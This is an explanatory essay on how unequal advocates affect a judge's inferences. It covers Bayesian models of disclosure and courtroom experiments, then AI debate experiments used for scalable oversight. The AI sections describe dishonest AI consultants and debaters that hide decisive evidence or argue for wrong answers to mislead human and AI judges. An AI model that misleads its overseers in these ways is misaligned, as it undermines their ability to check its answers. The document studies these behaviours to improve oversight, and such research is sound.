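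Suppose a claim is equally likely to be true or false. If it is false, it contains a flaw, which the opposing advocate finds with probability q and then reports. If it is true, there is no flaw to find. If the advocate says nothing, the probability that the claim is true is 1/(2 − q).

Silence can come about in two ways. The claim may be true, which has probability ½ and always leads to silence. Or the claim may be false and the advocate may have missed the flaw, which has probability ½(1 − q). True claims therefore make up this share of all the claims that nobody challenges:

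P(true | silence) = ½ / (½ + ½(1 − q)) = 1 / (2 − q)

The table applies the formula to 1,000 claims, half of them false.

| Chance of finding a flaw (q) | Claims left unchallenged | False claims among them | Chance that an unchallenged claim is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 500 | 50% |
| 0.3 | 850 | 350 | 59% |
| 0.6 | 700 | 200 | 71% |
| 0.9 | 550 | 50 | 91% |
| 1 | 500 | 0 | 100% |

A judge who mistakes an advocate with q = 0.3 for one with q = 0.9 will be 91% sure of claims that are false 41% of the time. If the opponent is absent, q is zero and the judge learns nothing from the silence.

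Knowing the true value of q makes the judge's confidence accurate, but it may not change any verdicts. The formula never gives less than ½, so a judge who simply picks the likelier answer accepts every unchallenged claim, however weak the advocate. That judge is right about all the true claims and a fraction q of the false ones, or (1 + q)/2 overall, which is 95% with the strong advocate and 65% with the weak one. Knowing q can change the verdict when the judge needs more certainty or starts with more doubt. A judge who must be 80% sure should accept an unchallenged claim only if q is at least 0.75. If only 30% of all claims are true, silence makes a claim more likely true than false only when q is above about 0.57.

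### Why a party might reveal everything

Economists model this kind of problem as a game in which the parties can hide evidence but cannot forge it. A main result is that a party may have to reveal everything, even with no opponent. Suppose a company has a safety record that scores between 1 and 10, and the judge knows that the company has it. If the judge treated silence as an average score of 5.5, every company with a 6 or better would show its record. Silence would then mean a score of 1 to 5, with an average of 3, so companies with a 4 or 5 would also want to show theirs. This process, which economists call unravelling, continues until only companies with a score of 1 have no reason to show their records.

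Milgrom and Roberts (1985), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, examined the common belief that competition between interested parties brings out all the relevant information. They found that competition may be unnecessary if the judge reasons strategically, knows what information matters and understands what the parties want. If the judge lacks that knowledge or sophistication, competition is not generally enough, but it can partly compensate when the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed.

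These results require parties who have the information. In Vaccari's (2023) summary, a judge can rely on interested parties if they are well informed and are deterred from misreporting. Unequal advocacy violates the first condition, because one side may not have the evidence or may not have looked for it. In the formula, unravelling is the case q = 1.

The same formula applies to a party who should have produced evidence. Suppose a tenant has the relevant receipts with probability q, the receipts are equally likely to help or hurt the tenant's case, and the tenant shows them only if they help. If the tenant shows none, the probability that the facts are against the tenant is again 1/(2 − q). A judge who overestimates how well the tenant keeps records will be too quick to infer that a tenant without receipts is hiding them.

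### Lawyers who advise on what to disclose

*Disclosure and Legal Advice* (Che and Severinov, 2017) models this uncertainty. Each of two parties may or may not have a piece of evidence, and the judge cannot tell who does. The judge and any lawyers know the legal strength of the case, which determines how helpful the evidence is, but a party without a lawyer has to guess how helpful its evidence would be.

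In the basic version of the model, where lawyers are free and disclose everything favourable, every case has the same result with or without them, even though one would expect a party without a lawyer to do worse. If neither side discloses anything, the judge rules for one party when the legal strength is above a certain level and for the other when it is below. Under this rule, a party without a lawyer makes only harmless mistakes. They may withhold a helpful document, but only in a case they would win without it, or they may disclose a damaging one in a case they would have lost anyway.

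This is consistent with the evidence from the Massachusetts District Court and from Philadelphia, because the lawyer in the model has only one job. The chance that a party has evidence is fixed, so a lawyer cannot raise it by interviewing witnesses or hiring an expert. The judge also knows how the parties decide what to disclose and makes no errors of inference. A real litigant without a lawyer may lose because nobody investigated the case, or because the judge misinterprets their silence.

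A lawyer can affect the result even in this model by sometimes leaving out favourable evidence that the client does not need. A judge who expects this is less likely to see silence as an attempt to hide something bad. Che and Severinov think only lawyers with a reputation for not wasting the court's time could do this credibly, since others would be tempted to produce everything helpful at the last moment. Withholding evidence this way helps the client but makes the rulings worse.

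The result changes when lawyers charge a fee. Parties with no evidence then hire one to show that they are not hiding anything, and so buy "the right to be silent without prejudice". The judge assumes the worst about anyone who has neither a lawyer nor evidence. In the model this improves accuracy, and a higher fee improves it more, because people with moderately bad evidence disclose it to avoid the fee. But the judge's inference makes sense only if going without a lawyer is a choice. Many tenants and debtors in American courts cannot afford one, and a judge who drew this inference about them would add to their disadvantage.

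### Silence on both sides

A judge may also hear nothing decisive from either party. If one party was much more likely to find proof, its failure to produce any is more revealing than the other's, so the result is not a tie.

Suppose the facts are equally likely to favour the plaintiff or the defendant, and only the side they favour can find proof. The plaintiff finds it with probability a and the defendant with probability b. If both are silent,

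P(facts favour the plaintiff | both silent) = (1 − a) / ((1 − a) + (1 − b)).

With a = 0.9 and b = 0.3, the probability that the plaintiff is right when neither side produces proof is 12.5%. The judge should therefore put the burden of proof on the plaintiff, ruling for the defendant, the weaker side, unless the plaintiff produces proof. A judge who follows that rule is right 95% of the time. If the judge puts the burden on the defendant instead, accuracy falls to 65%.

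In *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration*, Shin (1998) used this kind of reasoning to compare the two procedures. In his model, an arbitrator who is on average as well informed as the parties either investigates alone or listens to them. Shin found the adversarial procedure strictly better, because the arbitrator can allocate the burden of proof and so learn something from contests that look inconclusive. In a 1996 version of the paper, he traced the advantage to increasing returns, meaning that each improvement in a party's information is worth more than the last. Improvements in the arbitrator's own information do not have increasing returns.

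The numbers above show roughly why. An investigator who found the proof 60% of the time, the average of 0.9 and 0.3, and guessed otherwise would be right 80% of the time. So would a judge hearing two parties who each found it 60% of the time. A judge who hears the unequal parties and knows which is stronger is right 95% of the time. Inequality between advocates is therefore not always bad for accuracy, but it reduces it when the judge is mistaken about the inequality or ignores it.

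The District of Columbia's unemployment rules fit this argument because they put the burden of proof on the employer, who keeps the personnel records. But courts do not always put the burden on the better-informed side. In *Air Canada* it fell on the airline, which had not read the documents in dispute.

Shin's argument carries over less well to AI debate. In these models a party with the facts against it can conceal evidence but cannot invent any, so it eventually has nothing to offer. A strong AI debater defending a wrong answer can keep producing arguments, and a judge who cannot see their flaws will have no silence to draw an inference from.

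People may also fail to make the inference. Block and Parker (2000), in *Some Experimental Evidence on Decision Making*, tested Shin's prediction in laboratory proceedings that had failed to reveal the decisive facts. The participants who decided the cases did not reason as Shin's theory requires. Those in the adversarial version were more inclined than those in the inquisitorial version to divide the money equally. In the example above, an equal division would give half the money to a plaintiff with only a 12.5% chance of being in the right. The experiment is a reason not to assume that judges will correct for unequal advocates just because the information they need is available.

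### Selective evidence and a naive jury

Shin's judge has to reason carefully about why a party is silent. Froeb and Kobayashi (1996), in *Naive, Biased, Yet Bayesian*, asked how well a jury could do without such reasoning. Their jury starts with a bias and treats the statistical evidence it hears as a random sample, although the parties pay to produce that evidence and select what to present. Froeb and Kobayashi found that the jury still reaches the decision it would reach with full information, as long as both sides choose to produce evidence.

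Suppose, for example, that a coin lands heads 70% of the time, and a jury has to decide whether it favours heads or tails. Each side flips it 100 times and reports only the results that help its case. One side reports about 70 heads and the other about 30 tails. The jury naively treats these as 100 ordinary flips and correctly concludes that the coin favours heads. The two sides' selective reporting cancels out because the side that is right finds favourable evidence more easily.

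Suppose the side arguing for heads has the resources for only 20 flips. It reports about 14 heads, its opponent still reports 30 tails, and the jury wrongly decides that the coin favours tails, although both sides produced evidence and neither lied. In this example, both sides must search about equally hard, not just take part. A judge who knew how many times each side had flipped the coin could correct the mistake, since 14 heads in 20 flips is still 70%. Courts almost never have that number. Lawyers who present three favourable experts do not normally say how many others they consulted.

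In a later paper, *Evidence Production in Adversarial vs. Inquisitorial Regimes* (2000), Kobayashi and Froeb compared each party's best evidence with the average of a neutral investigator's sample. The parties have better information but the investigator is neutral, and neither system was better in general. A comparison of the parties' best evidence also depends on effort, because a party that looks at fewer documents will usually have a weaker best document.

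### Paying someone to look

Both the coin example and the formula treat the amount of searching as given. Dewatripont and Tirole (1999), in *Advocates*, asked how to get people to search when rewards can depend only on the final decision. Suppose a single investigator looks for reasons to change a policy in either of two directions. The policy will stay the same if the investigator finds nothing, but it may also stay the same if they find strong reasons on both sides, because these can cancel out. An investigator who is rewarded when the policy stays the same has little reason to look. One who is rewarded only when it changes will want to hide the reasons on one side after finding reasons on both. It is easier to hire two advocates and pay each when their own side wins.

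*Partisan Advocates*, a later article in the same line of research, also found that partisan agents cost less to hire than impartial ones. It extended the theory to contracts that reward agents based on the information they provide as well as on the decision.

The theory depends on each advocate gaining from a win and being able to afford to investigate. Dewatripont and Tirole's model also assumes that the parties start out knowing equally little about the facts. Appointed lawyers in Philadelphia were paid flat fees, so they had almost no financial incentive to win. Tenants facing eviction had a strong reason to want to win but may not have been able to afford to investigate.

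Demougin and Deffains (2008), in *The Inquisitorial and the Adversarial Procedure in a Criminal Court Setting*, modeled this second difficulty. In their model, adversarial procedure had lower social costs for any given level of justice. But inquisitorial procedure could be better overall, because the state controls what everyone spends on investigation. Under adversarial procedure, the main limit on spending is personal wealth, which can lead to large inequalities.

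The imbalance can persist even when neither party is poor. In *Expert Asymmetry*, Granato, Callister and Pang (2026) found that defendants in American securities litigation have an advantage in experts. They argue that better contracts could remove this advantage in some individual claims, but that it is probably unavoidable in class actions, where one case covers many people's claims. They consider this a new argument for inquisitorial methods, including more court-appointed experts.

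Emons and Fluet (2016) find that when reporting evidence is costly, even parties who have found it typically never reveal everything. They also show that a judge can sometimes get a better result by taking an active role and barring one party from reporting.

### Law students who paid for facts

*Discovery and Presentation of Evidence in Adversary and Nonadversary Proceedings* (Lind, Thibaut and Walker, 1973) tested whether partisan lawyers search harder for evidence. In the experiment, 104 first-year law students acted as lawyers in a case about a tavern stabbing, where the only question was whether the defendant had acted in self-defence. The students had five opportunities to exchange points, which they wanted to keep, for facts from the experimenter. Each new fact took more points than the one before, much as evidence gets harder to find once an investigator has collected the easy evidence.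 Afterwards the students chose which facts to pass on to the judge.

Half the students were partisans, whose payment depended partly on winning for a client. The other half were neutral and were told to help the judge reach a fair and accurate decision. The researchers also varied whether a student believed the opposing lawyer was partisan or neutral, and whether 25%, 50% or 75% of the facts favoured the student's side.

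Partisans searched harder than neutral students when the facts were against them. With 25% of the facts in their favour, they bought an average of 26 facts, compared with about 20 for neutral students. When half or three-quarters of the facts were favourable, the differences were small enough to be due to chance.

In presenting the evidence, partisans passed on almost nothing that hurt their client, while neutral students passed on nearly the same mix they had found. To see what a judge would have heard, the researchers matched students into pairs:

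| Lawyers | Balance of facts discovered | Balance of facts presented |
|---|---|---|
| Two neutral lawyers | 50–50 | about 50–50 |
| Two neutral lawyers | 25–75 | about 25–75 |
| Two partisans | 50–50 | about 50–50 |
| Two partisans | 25–75 | about 36–64 |
| One partisan, one neutral | 50–50 | 60–40 for the partisan |
| One partisan, one neutral | 25–75 against the partisan | about 33–67 |
| One partisan, one neutral | 75–25 for the partisan | 88–12 |

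The difference in effort roughly accounts for the shift from 25–75 to 36–64. Student partisans facing another partisan bought 27.5 facts on average when the evidence was against them and 17 when it was for them. A quarter of 27.5 is about 7, and three-quarters of 17 is about 13, so if each side presented only its favourable facts, the balance would be roughly 35–65.

Lind and colleagues point out that this extra effort can help when the first facts found are unrepresentative, because the losing side keeps looking and may find the rest. But when the first facts are representative, the extra effort makes the case look closer to the judge than it is. Two neutral lawyers would report the first facts faithfully, even if those facts happened to be unrepresentative.

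The pairs with one partisan most resemble unequal advocacy. They shifted the evidence towards the partisan's side by roughly 10 percentage points, whether the facts were good, bad or balanced. A judge who knew about the pairing could correct for this shift, but one who assumed two partisans would take a 60–40 presentation at face value even though the discovered evidence was evenly balanced.

The experiment is less reassuring about unskilled or badly paid lawyers. Every student faced the same prices for facts, and those with weak evidence could see that they were behind. To make the extra effort, advocates must know they are behind and be able to afford more evidence. The defence lawyer in *Hinton v. Alabama* thought he had only $1,000 to spend on an expert. The study also measured only the evidence that would reach a judge, and nobody decided the cases. Some students had no real opponent,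 so the researchers put many of the pairs together afterwards. Partisan and neutral lawyers delivered about the same number of different facts, between 18 and 20 per pair, so the study does not support the common claim that rivalry brings out more evidence.

### Questioning the side that spoke

When one party has presented evidence and the other is silent, the judge can try to find out whether the first is hiding something. Fluet and Lanzi (2026) modelled this situation in *Adversarial disclosure with cross-examination*, building on Shin's work. In their model, a plaintiff shows the court one favourable document. A second document may exist that would settle the case, and the plaintiff would hide it if it helped the defendant. The defendant would produce it, but has to find it first.

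The judge's suspicion should therefore depend on how likely the defendant was to find the second document. Let e be that probability. In Fluet and Lanzi's model, the chance that the plaintiff is hiding something is

h(1 − e) / (s + h(1 − e)),

where h is the probability that a damaging second document exists behind a favourable first one, and s is the probability that the favourable document is all there is. In one of their numerical examples, h is 0.075 and s is 0.25. If the defendant had no chance of finding the evidence, the formula puts the chance of concealment at 23%. It falls to 13% if the defendant had an even chance, and 3% if the chance was 90%. The probability that the plaintiff deserves to win rises from 54% to 61% and then to 68%. The plaintiff wins in all three situations, so a judge who got e wrong would have the wrong level of confidence but give the same verdict.

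In the model, cross-examination of the plaintiff by the defendant's lawyer does not reduce the overall rate of error for a given amount of evidence, but shifts some of the errors from one side to the other. The lawyer wants the plaintiff to look dishonest whether or not the plaintiff has hidden evidence. The best line of questioning therefore makes the plaintiff fail as often as possible, up to the point where failure leaves the judge exactly undecided, and the judge then rules for the defendant. In Fluet and Lanzi's example, 85% of plaintiffs who hid evidence fail, but so do 44% of those who hid nothing.

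It also discourages both sides from investigating. The plaintiff expects to win less often, and the defendant can rely on questions instead of evidence. In the example, the plaintiff's chance of finding the evidence drops from 86% to 79% and the defendant's from 50% to 31%, so the judge ends up less well informed.

Follow-up questions fix part of this. If the plaintiff's lawyer can ask the question that the opponent avoided, some honest plaintiffs and some dishonest ones recover their credibility, but in the model the judge makes fewer errors overall with the same evidence. Whether the whole procedure is better than allowing no questions depends on how much investigation it discourages. Fluet and Lanzi note that questions from the judge can replace the lawyer's follow-up.

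In the model, the lawyers on both sides are equally able to extract information. A litigant without a lawyer may face skilled cross-examination and have nobody to ask follow-up questions, so the judge would have to ask them. This is more limited help than searching for arguments on the litigant's behalf, because the judge is only drawing out the rest of an answer that the other side cut short.

### What a judge needs to know about the advocates

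To use the formula, the judge needs to know an advocate's chance of finding the kind of flaw in question. General reputation can mislead, because a lawyer might catch 90% of mistakes in a set of accounts but only 10% of forged signatures. If the judge initially thought the accounts and a signature were each 50% likely to be sound, that lawyer's silence would raise the probability to 91% for the accounts but only 53% for the signature.

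A judge who knows only the average quality of advocates can estimate how often unchallenged claims are true overall, but not how likely each one is to be true. If half the advocates have q = 0.9 and the other half q = 0.3, unchallenged claims are true 71% of the time. A judge who is 71% confident in every unchallenged claim will be right on average, but too doubtful when the advocate was strong and too confident when the advocate was weak.

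The averages can also fail if true claims tend to have stronger advocates, which is the selection problem that Greiner and Pattanayak used a lottery to avoid. A claimant's failure to find a lawyer may be evidence about the claim. The judge then has to consider separately what the advocate would have found and why this advocate, or nobody, took the case.

An experimenter can estimate q directly by giving an advocate claims with known flaws and counting how many it finds. AI researchers can also compare a critic's performance with its judge's. But the flaws in such a test have to be known or planted, and they may be easier to find than the ones that matter. If they are, the estimate of q will be too high, and the judge will trust silence too much. A court has no comparable way to test a lawyer before hearing a case.

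Even a judge who knows q exactly cannot tell which unchallenged claims are false. With q = 0.3, the judge knows that about 350 of the 850 unchallenged claims are false, but they look the same as the other 500. The judge can refuse to decide, ask for more evidence or get another advocate to look. If the judge must rule and chooses the likelier answer for each claim, all 350 false claims are accepted. For flaws that no feasible search would find, q is close to zero for every advocate, so a more evenly matched opponent would be silent too.

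## Human debaters at New York University, and the same model on both sides

Evenly matched advocates are easier to arrange in an experiment than in a court. For their experiment, Michael and colleagues recruited people to stand in for AI systems more capable than those of 2023. Twelve of the nineteen participants were undergraduates on New York University's debate team. The others were six of the researchers and a master's student with six years' experience of Jewish legal reasoning. The participants took turns debating and judging questions about science-fiction stories that only the debaters had read.

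Most people with only 45 seconds to look at the story had answered the questions wrongly, while everyone with unlimited time had answered correctly. The judges had almost no information at first, and in 91% of debates their opening estimate was within five percentage points of 50–50.

Each debater could write 750 characters per turn, including up to 250 characters of quotation. The software highlighted genuine quotations, so a debater could misinterpret a passage but not pass off an invented one as verified. After simultaneous opening statements, the debaters spoke in turn. Between rounds, the judge could ask questions and update a probability that both debaters saw, then stop the debate or accept a small penalty to continue. By the end of an average debate, the judge had seen only 3.5% of the story.

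### One question, with and without an opponent

In the story *The Cool War*, a Russian spy named Pashkov sells ammunition to two Cuban agents. The judge had to decide whether Pashkov wanted to use the agents as scapegoats for his own plans (the correct answer) or wanted them to cause trouble for the Americans.

The honest debater opened with the Cubans' arrest and their complaint that a Russian had framed them. The opponent quoted Pashkov telling the Cubans that his side favoured "any disturbance close to the United States", and the judge became 70% confident in the wrong answer. Two rounds later, the honest debater pointed out that the sale came before the arrest, and quoted a line in which Pashkov leaves the Cubans' invoice in a stolen car. The judge finished 99% sure of the correct answer.

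A different judge heard the same question in a consultancy, from a consultant arguing for the wrong answer. This judge suspected something was missing and asked what evidence an opponent would use. The consultant mentioned the arrest but left out the planted invoice and the complaint about being framed. After eleven rounds the judge chose the wrong answer with 60% confidence, remarking that evidence might be hidden.

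### Where the wrong decisions came from

Overall, judges were right in 84% of human debates and 74% of human consultancies. Because some questions were ambiguous or faulty, Michael and colleagues estimated that even a judge who had read the story would be right only about 92.5% of the time. The difference between debate and consultancy was narrowly statistically significant (p = 0.04). The researchers had added consultancy partway through, when some of the participants had changed, but the difference remained barely significant after an adjustment for who was judging.

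| Condition | Sessions | Correct decisions | Average rounds | New quotation per round (limit 500 characters) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human debate | 154 | 84% | 2.7 | 362 |
| Human consultancy | 96 | 74% | 4.0 | 402 |
| GPT-4 debate | 87 | 78% | 3.8 | 127 |
| GPT-4 consultancy | 76 | 80% | 4.2 | 169 |

Michael and colleagues then labelled the causes of judges' mistakes in the human sessions. In 46% of the wrong debate decisions, the honest debater had missed an important argument or piece of evidence. In 33%, the judge had stopped too early, either after a single round (25%) or immediately after switching answers, before anyone could respond to the judge's new reasoning (8%). One debate could have several labels, so these figures overlap.

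Stopping too early looks easy to fix. Michael and colleagues suggest making judges continue for at least one more round after the opening round or a change of mind. The judge in the *Cool War* debate would have been wrong if they had stopped after one round. The penalty for continuing was already small, since a judge who was 90% sure needed to expect a gain of only about two percentage points in confidence for another round to be worthwhile. The researchers suspect that judges also considered their own time and effort, which did not affect their scores.

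The honest debaters' mistakes are harder to interpret. Michael and colleagues find them encouraging, because more skilled debaters should make fewer. By contrast, 52% of the errors in human consultancy happened because the judge could not get key evidence out of a dishonest consultant, and a more skilled consultant would hide it better. But Michael and colleagues acknowledge that a more skilled dishonest debater would also be harder to beat. The percentages come from only about two dozen wrong decisions. The researchers also labelled mistakes only in debates the judge decided wrongly, so we don't know how often an honest debater missed something just as important and still won.

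### GPT-4 against itself

The experiment also included debates between two GPT-4 debaters. Human judges were right 78% of the time in these debates, compared with 80% when they questioned a single GPT-4 consultant. The difference could easily be chance, so adding a second, equally able debater had no detectable benefit.

GPT-4 used the story poorly. It quoted about a third as much new text per round as the human debaters, and 35% of what it quoted in debates was repetition, compared with 3% for humans. On the *Cool War* question, both GPT-4 debaters based their opposing cases on Pashkov's remark about the United States and quoted it repeatedly. Judges also gave GPT-4 lower marks for how well it responded to its opponent.

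GPT-4 was also bad at defending wrong answers. Judges were right 87% of the time when a GPT-4 consultant argued for the wrong answer, but only 74% when it argued for the right one. Dishonest human consultants fooled the judge in 40% of cases. GPT-4 consultancy therefore looks safer than human consultancy partly because GPT-4 was less able to mislead judges.

### The comparison with courts

Michael and colleagues list several criticisms that legal writers have made of adversarial procedure, and discuss what AI debate might inherit from it. Marvin Frankel complained in 1977 that results depend on the advocates' relative skill and the tricks they know. Keith Findley wrote in 2011 that American prosecutors have more money than the defence, better access to the crime scene, and the cooperation of police and forensic laboratories. He also criticised "trial by ambush", in which lawyers keep evidence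 secret until the other side has no time to prepare. Other complaints are that trials are so slow and expensive that many defendants accept plea bargains against their own interests, and that partisan lawyers distort the facts, for example in how they handle witnesses.

The usual alternative is inquisitorial procedure, led by a neutral investigator. Michael and colleagues reply that an AI system could fill that role only if its developers already knew how to reward it for seeking the truth, which is the problem debate is supposed to solve.

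Like Irving and colleagues, they suggest using the same model to argue both sides, which may remove differences in skill and in access to information. Long debates are also much less of a burden when people don't have to conduct them. The researchers leave open whether comparing two hostile versions of the facts leads to the truth, even when the debaters are evenly matched.

The proposal has several advantages. Two copies of a model can have the same training, documents and computing power, whereas no court could have given every murder defendant in Philadelphia the same lawyer as the prosecution. If developers train one model in both roles, both sides can use anything it learns about attacking an argument. If the model is competent, identical debaters could also come closer than most courtrooms to the result that competent lawyers on both sides would produce, which is Greiner and Pattanayak's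 stand-in for the correct result.

Two studies made the proposal look more practical. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) put copies of one model on both sides of debates about similar stories. AI judges were right 76% of the time and human judges 88%, compared with 54% and 78% for consultancy. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) found that debate also beat consultancy across nine tasks, but had little or no advantage over letting the judge answer alone unless the debaters had an article the judge could not read.

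Khan and colleagues also held a tournament between 20 versions of four models. Debaters were more persuasive when they argued for the correct answer, and this advantage was larger for the more persuasive debaters. If that holds generally, developers could match the two sides, improve both, and expect the truth to win more often. Kenton and colleagues found that every debater did better when arguing for the correct answer, but the advantage did not clearly grow with skill.

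### Equal copies still miss evidence

Even in Khan and colleagues' debates, the correct side often argued badly. In the final test with human judges, GPT-4-Turbo wrote sixteen drafts of each argument, and a model that had not read the story picked the one it rated most persuasive. The researchers read the debates that judges got wrong and labelled them much as Michael and colleagues had.

| Problem in debates the judge got wrong | Human debaters (Michael and colleagues) | Copies of GPT-4-Turbo (Khan and colleagues) |
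|---|---|---|
| Correct side used evidence badly | 46% | 67% |
| Correct side did not answer its opponent properly | 21% | 26% |
| Judge overlooked something clear | 38% | 25% |
| Judge relied on a false intuition | 29% | 5% |
| Judge stopped after one round | 25% | Not possible (always three rounds) |
| Correct answer was hard to show with quotations | Not a category | 26% |

The two teams applied the labels themselves, so small differences between the columns mean little. But 67% is high for debaters with identical abilities and access to the whole story. Often the debater with the correct answer did not use a line in the story that would have settled the question.

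One reason is that the two sides need different evidence, so one side can have a harder task even when the same model argues both. Suppose a debater has a 60% chance of noticing any particular line in a story. If the correct answer depends on one decisive line, the honest debater has a 60% chance of finding it. If any of three misleading lines would make the wrong answer look plausible, the dishonest debater has a 94% chance (1 − 0.4³) of finding at least one, assuming it notices each line independently. On another question, the honest side might have the better chance.

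Speaking order can also give one of two equally skilled debaters an advantage. When debaters speak in turn, the second can respond to everything the first says, but the first can't reply to the second's last point. Kenton and colleagues found no significant difference between speaking in turn and speaking simultaneously. However, a 2025 study of debaters' beliefs, described below, found that its AI judge strongly favoured the second speaker in nearly every pairing.

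### A debater that will not fight for the wrong answer

Developers train most commercial models to be honest, which makes them less likely to argue for a false answer. Khan and colleagues found that their debaters often conceded when assigned a false answer, and on general-knowledge and mathematics questions no change to the instructions fixed this. The researchers chose long stories partly because they usually contain something to quote in favour of a wrong answer.

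This inequality helps the honest side, so it makes debate look better than it is. Khan and colleagues point out that if the wrong side always gives up, the judge will always be right, but the procedure will be useless for questions whose answer the model does not know. Kenton and colleagues mention the same weakness in their experiments.

The problem persists with better models. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated unfamiliar scientific and technological developments. The researchers expected that models trained to be truthful might drift towards the same position in different words, so they required each debater to keep to a line of reasoning that matched a broader true or false view of the topic.

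With this rule, debate raised human judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy brought no improvement. The starting figure is low because the researchers arranged for about half the judges to hold a false general belief about the topic. But 57.6% is not far above the 50% expected from guessing, and it is well below the 84% and 88% in the story experiments, where judges had no strong opinions and could rely on verified quotations. Results were mixed for AI judges without assigned beliefs. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that could be due to chance.

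### Arguing for what the model already believes

Two copies of a model also start with the same opinions, so in a debate one of them has to argue against its own. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) tested whether this matters.

The researchers began with 300 questions that have no agreed answer, most of them moral dilemmas. One is whether a scientist should continue a project that the military will probably use for mass destruction. To find out what a model believed, they asked it each question five times, told it to take a clear position, and recorded its most common answer. Then they reworded the question and checked whether the answer stayed the same. They dropped every question on which any of the four models was inconsistent, which left 145. "Belief" here means a position that a model states reliably,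 and the researchers call this measure relatively weak.

The debaters were GPT-o3, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, and a less capable model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, judged. Every model debated every other one. In the main format, both debaters wrote simultaneously for three rounds, and each argued both sides of every question. The researchers summarised the results as Elo ratings, a system from chess in which the difference between two ratings predicts who will win:

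P(debater 1 wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^((E₂ − E₁)/400)).

GPT-o3 had the highest rating (+110.7), followed by Claude Sonnet 4 (+12.9), GPT-4o (−35.3) and Gemini 2.0 Flash (−88.3). The researchers then rated each model as if it were two players, one arguing for its own belief and one arguing against it. All four had a higher rating when they argued for what they believed.

In a second set of debates, where the models spoke in turn, GPT-o3 was about 100 points ahead of Claude Sonnet 4 overall, but the two were almost level when each defended its own belief. Most of the gap came from debates in which Claude had to argue against its belief. How evenly matched two advocates are can therefore depend on whether they believe the side they are arguing.

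If a model's rating were 100 points higher when it argued for its belief, then by the formula, the copy arguing for that belief would beat the other copy 64% of the time, even though the two have the same abilities. Carro and colleagues did not test this directly, because no model in their tournament debated itself.

The judge's prior beliefs are another possible explanation for their result. The judge chose the same position in about 85% of its decisions on a given question, whichever models were debating, and Carro and colleagues think its prior beliefs played a substantial part, though they did not measure them. If the judge tended to share the debaters' beliefs, a model would win more often on the side it believed even if it argued no better there. Letting each model argue both sides does not rule this out, since the judge would favour the same position each time.

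Carro and colleagues also gave another model, GPT-5-chat, pairs of arguments that one model had written on the same question, one for its belief and one against it, without saying which was which. GPT-5-chat usually rated the argument against the model's belief as clearer, more relevant and better supported by evidence. Carro and colleagues suggest that defending a position one rejects may take more elaborate arguments, as lying does for people, but they are unsure whether this applies to AI. If GPT-5-chat was right, the models won more often with worse arguments, so the advantage probably came from something other than how well they argued.

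Because these questions have no correct answers, the study cannot show whether a model's beliefs help the honest side. Kenton and colleagues came closer to testing this by using factual questions. In some of their comparisons, one copy of a model argued for the answer the model would have given, and another copy argued for the alternative. AI judges were less accurate when the model's own answer was wrong and the honest debater had to argue against it. Part of the drop may be because those questions were harder. Even so, the judges were much more accurate on those questions after a debate than after hearing a single consultant argue for the model's wrong answer.

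A belief that both copies share therefore helps the honest debater when it is true and hurts when it is false. False shared beliefs worry people who want to supervise AI systems, because a model's confident mistakes are among the errors they most need to catch. Both copies may also overlook the same flaw in an argument, so the fact that neither objects is weak evidence that the argument is sound.

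Carro and colleagues propose telling human judges that models are more persuasive when they argue for what they believe. An experimenter could go further by asking the model which answer it prefers before the debate and telling the judge. But on most questions a capable model's answer is good evidence about the truth, so the judge might adopt it and ignore the debate.

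## Experiments that give one AI advocate the advantage

Developers who use two copies of a model are trying to remove differences between the advocates. Two studies from 2026 deliberately introduced a difference to see how much it would sway the judge. One had stronger and weaker AI models argue real legal disputes, and the other gave one of two debaters a more persuasive style.

### Appeals that divided the judges

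*Persuadability and LLMs as Legal Decision Tools* (Suttle and Lillis, 2026) used 15 appeals, five each from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. At least one judge had dissented in every case, which Suttle and Lillis took as a sign that competent lawyers would disagree about the answer. They borrowed this idea and the American cases from *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (Blair-Stanek and Van Durme, 2025), which used 500 decisions in which a U.S. federal appeals court split two to one.

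Blair-Stanek and Van Durme had an AI model condense each case into three paragraphs of facts and one paragraph of argument for each side. They told it to make both sides equally strong, and it changed the names so that other models would not recognise the case. Three leading models of the time then agreed with the real court in 46% to 54% of cases, about the rate expected from guessing. They sometimes contradicted themselves when asked the same question again. A legal expert who reviewed pairs of contradictory answers found no unsound analysis, only differences in how the model had weighed the arguments.

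Agreement with the court is therefore a poor test of whether a judge got one of these cases right. Suttle and Lillis asked how much it mattered who argued each side, and did not try to measure accuracy.

Suttle and Lillis used GPT-4o, GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 as advocates. Early tests suggested that these models were not equally persuasive. Each model wrote several arguments of up to 300 words for both sides of every case, and was told to stay honest and faithful to the facts. For each trial, Suttle and Lillis drew a case at random, gave the two parties arguments by different models, and asked an AI judge to decide. Neither side could answer the other, so this was closer to an exchange of short briefs than to a debate. They tested 20 judges 1,200 times each, counting the same model at two reasoning settings as two judges.

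### The measure of persuadability

Because the advocates argued for randomly chosen sides, each should win half of its cases before a judge that takes no notice of them. For two advocates that meet n times and win m₁ and m₂ of those cases, Suttle and Lillis define the judge's persuadability as

p₂ = |m₁ − m₂| / 2n.

If one advocate wins 70 out of 100 cases against another, p₂ is 0.2, the difference between 70% and an even split. The judge's overall score is the average over all six pairings of the four advocates.

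The first version of the paper reported that stronger advocates typically won 58% to 71% of the time, depending on the judge. The scores in the extended version support the 58%, but the highest score is 0.2008, so the upper figure should be 70%. In the most uneven pairings, the stronger advocate won from 63% to just over 90% of the time, exceeding 90% only when DeepSeek-chat was the judge. When the larger OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models judged, the stronger advocate won about 60% to 63% of cases on average and 66% to 79% in the most uneven pairing.

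"Stronger" here means the advocate that a given judge preferred, although the judges consistently found GPT-4o the least persuasive. The formula doesn't depend on which advocate was ahead, so luck can only raise the score. With about 100 trials per pairing, a judge unaffected by the advocates would still score about 0.04. The lowest averages therefore overstate the advocates' influence somewhat, but every judge scored higher than chance would explain.

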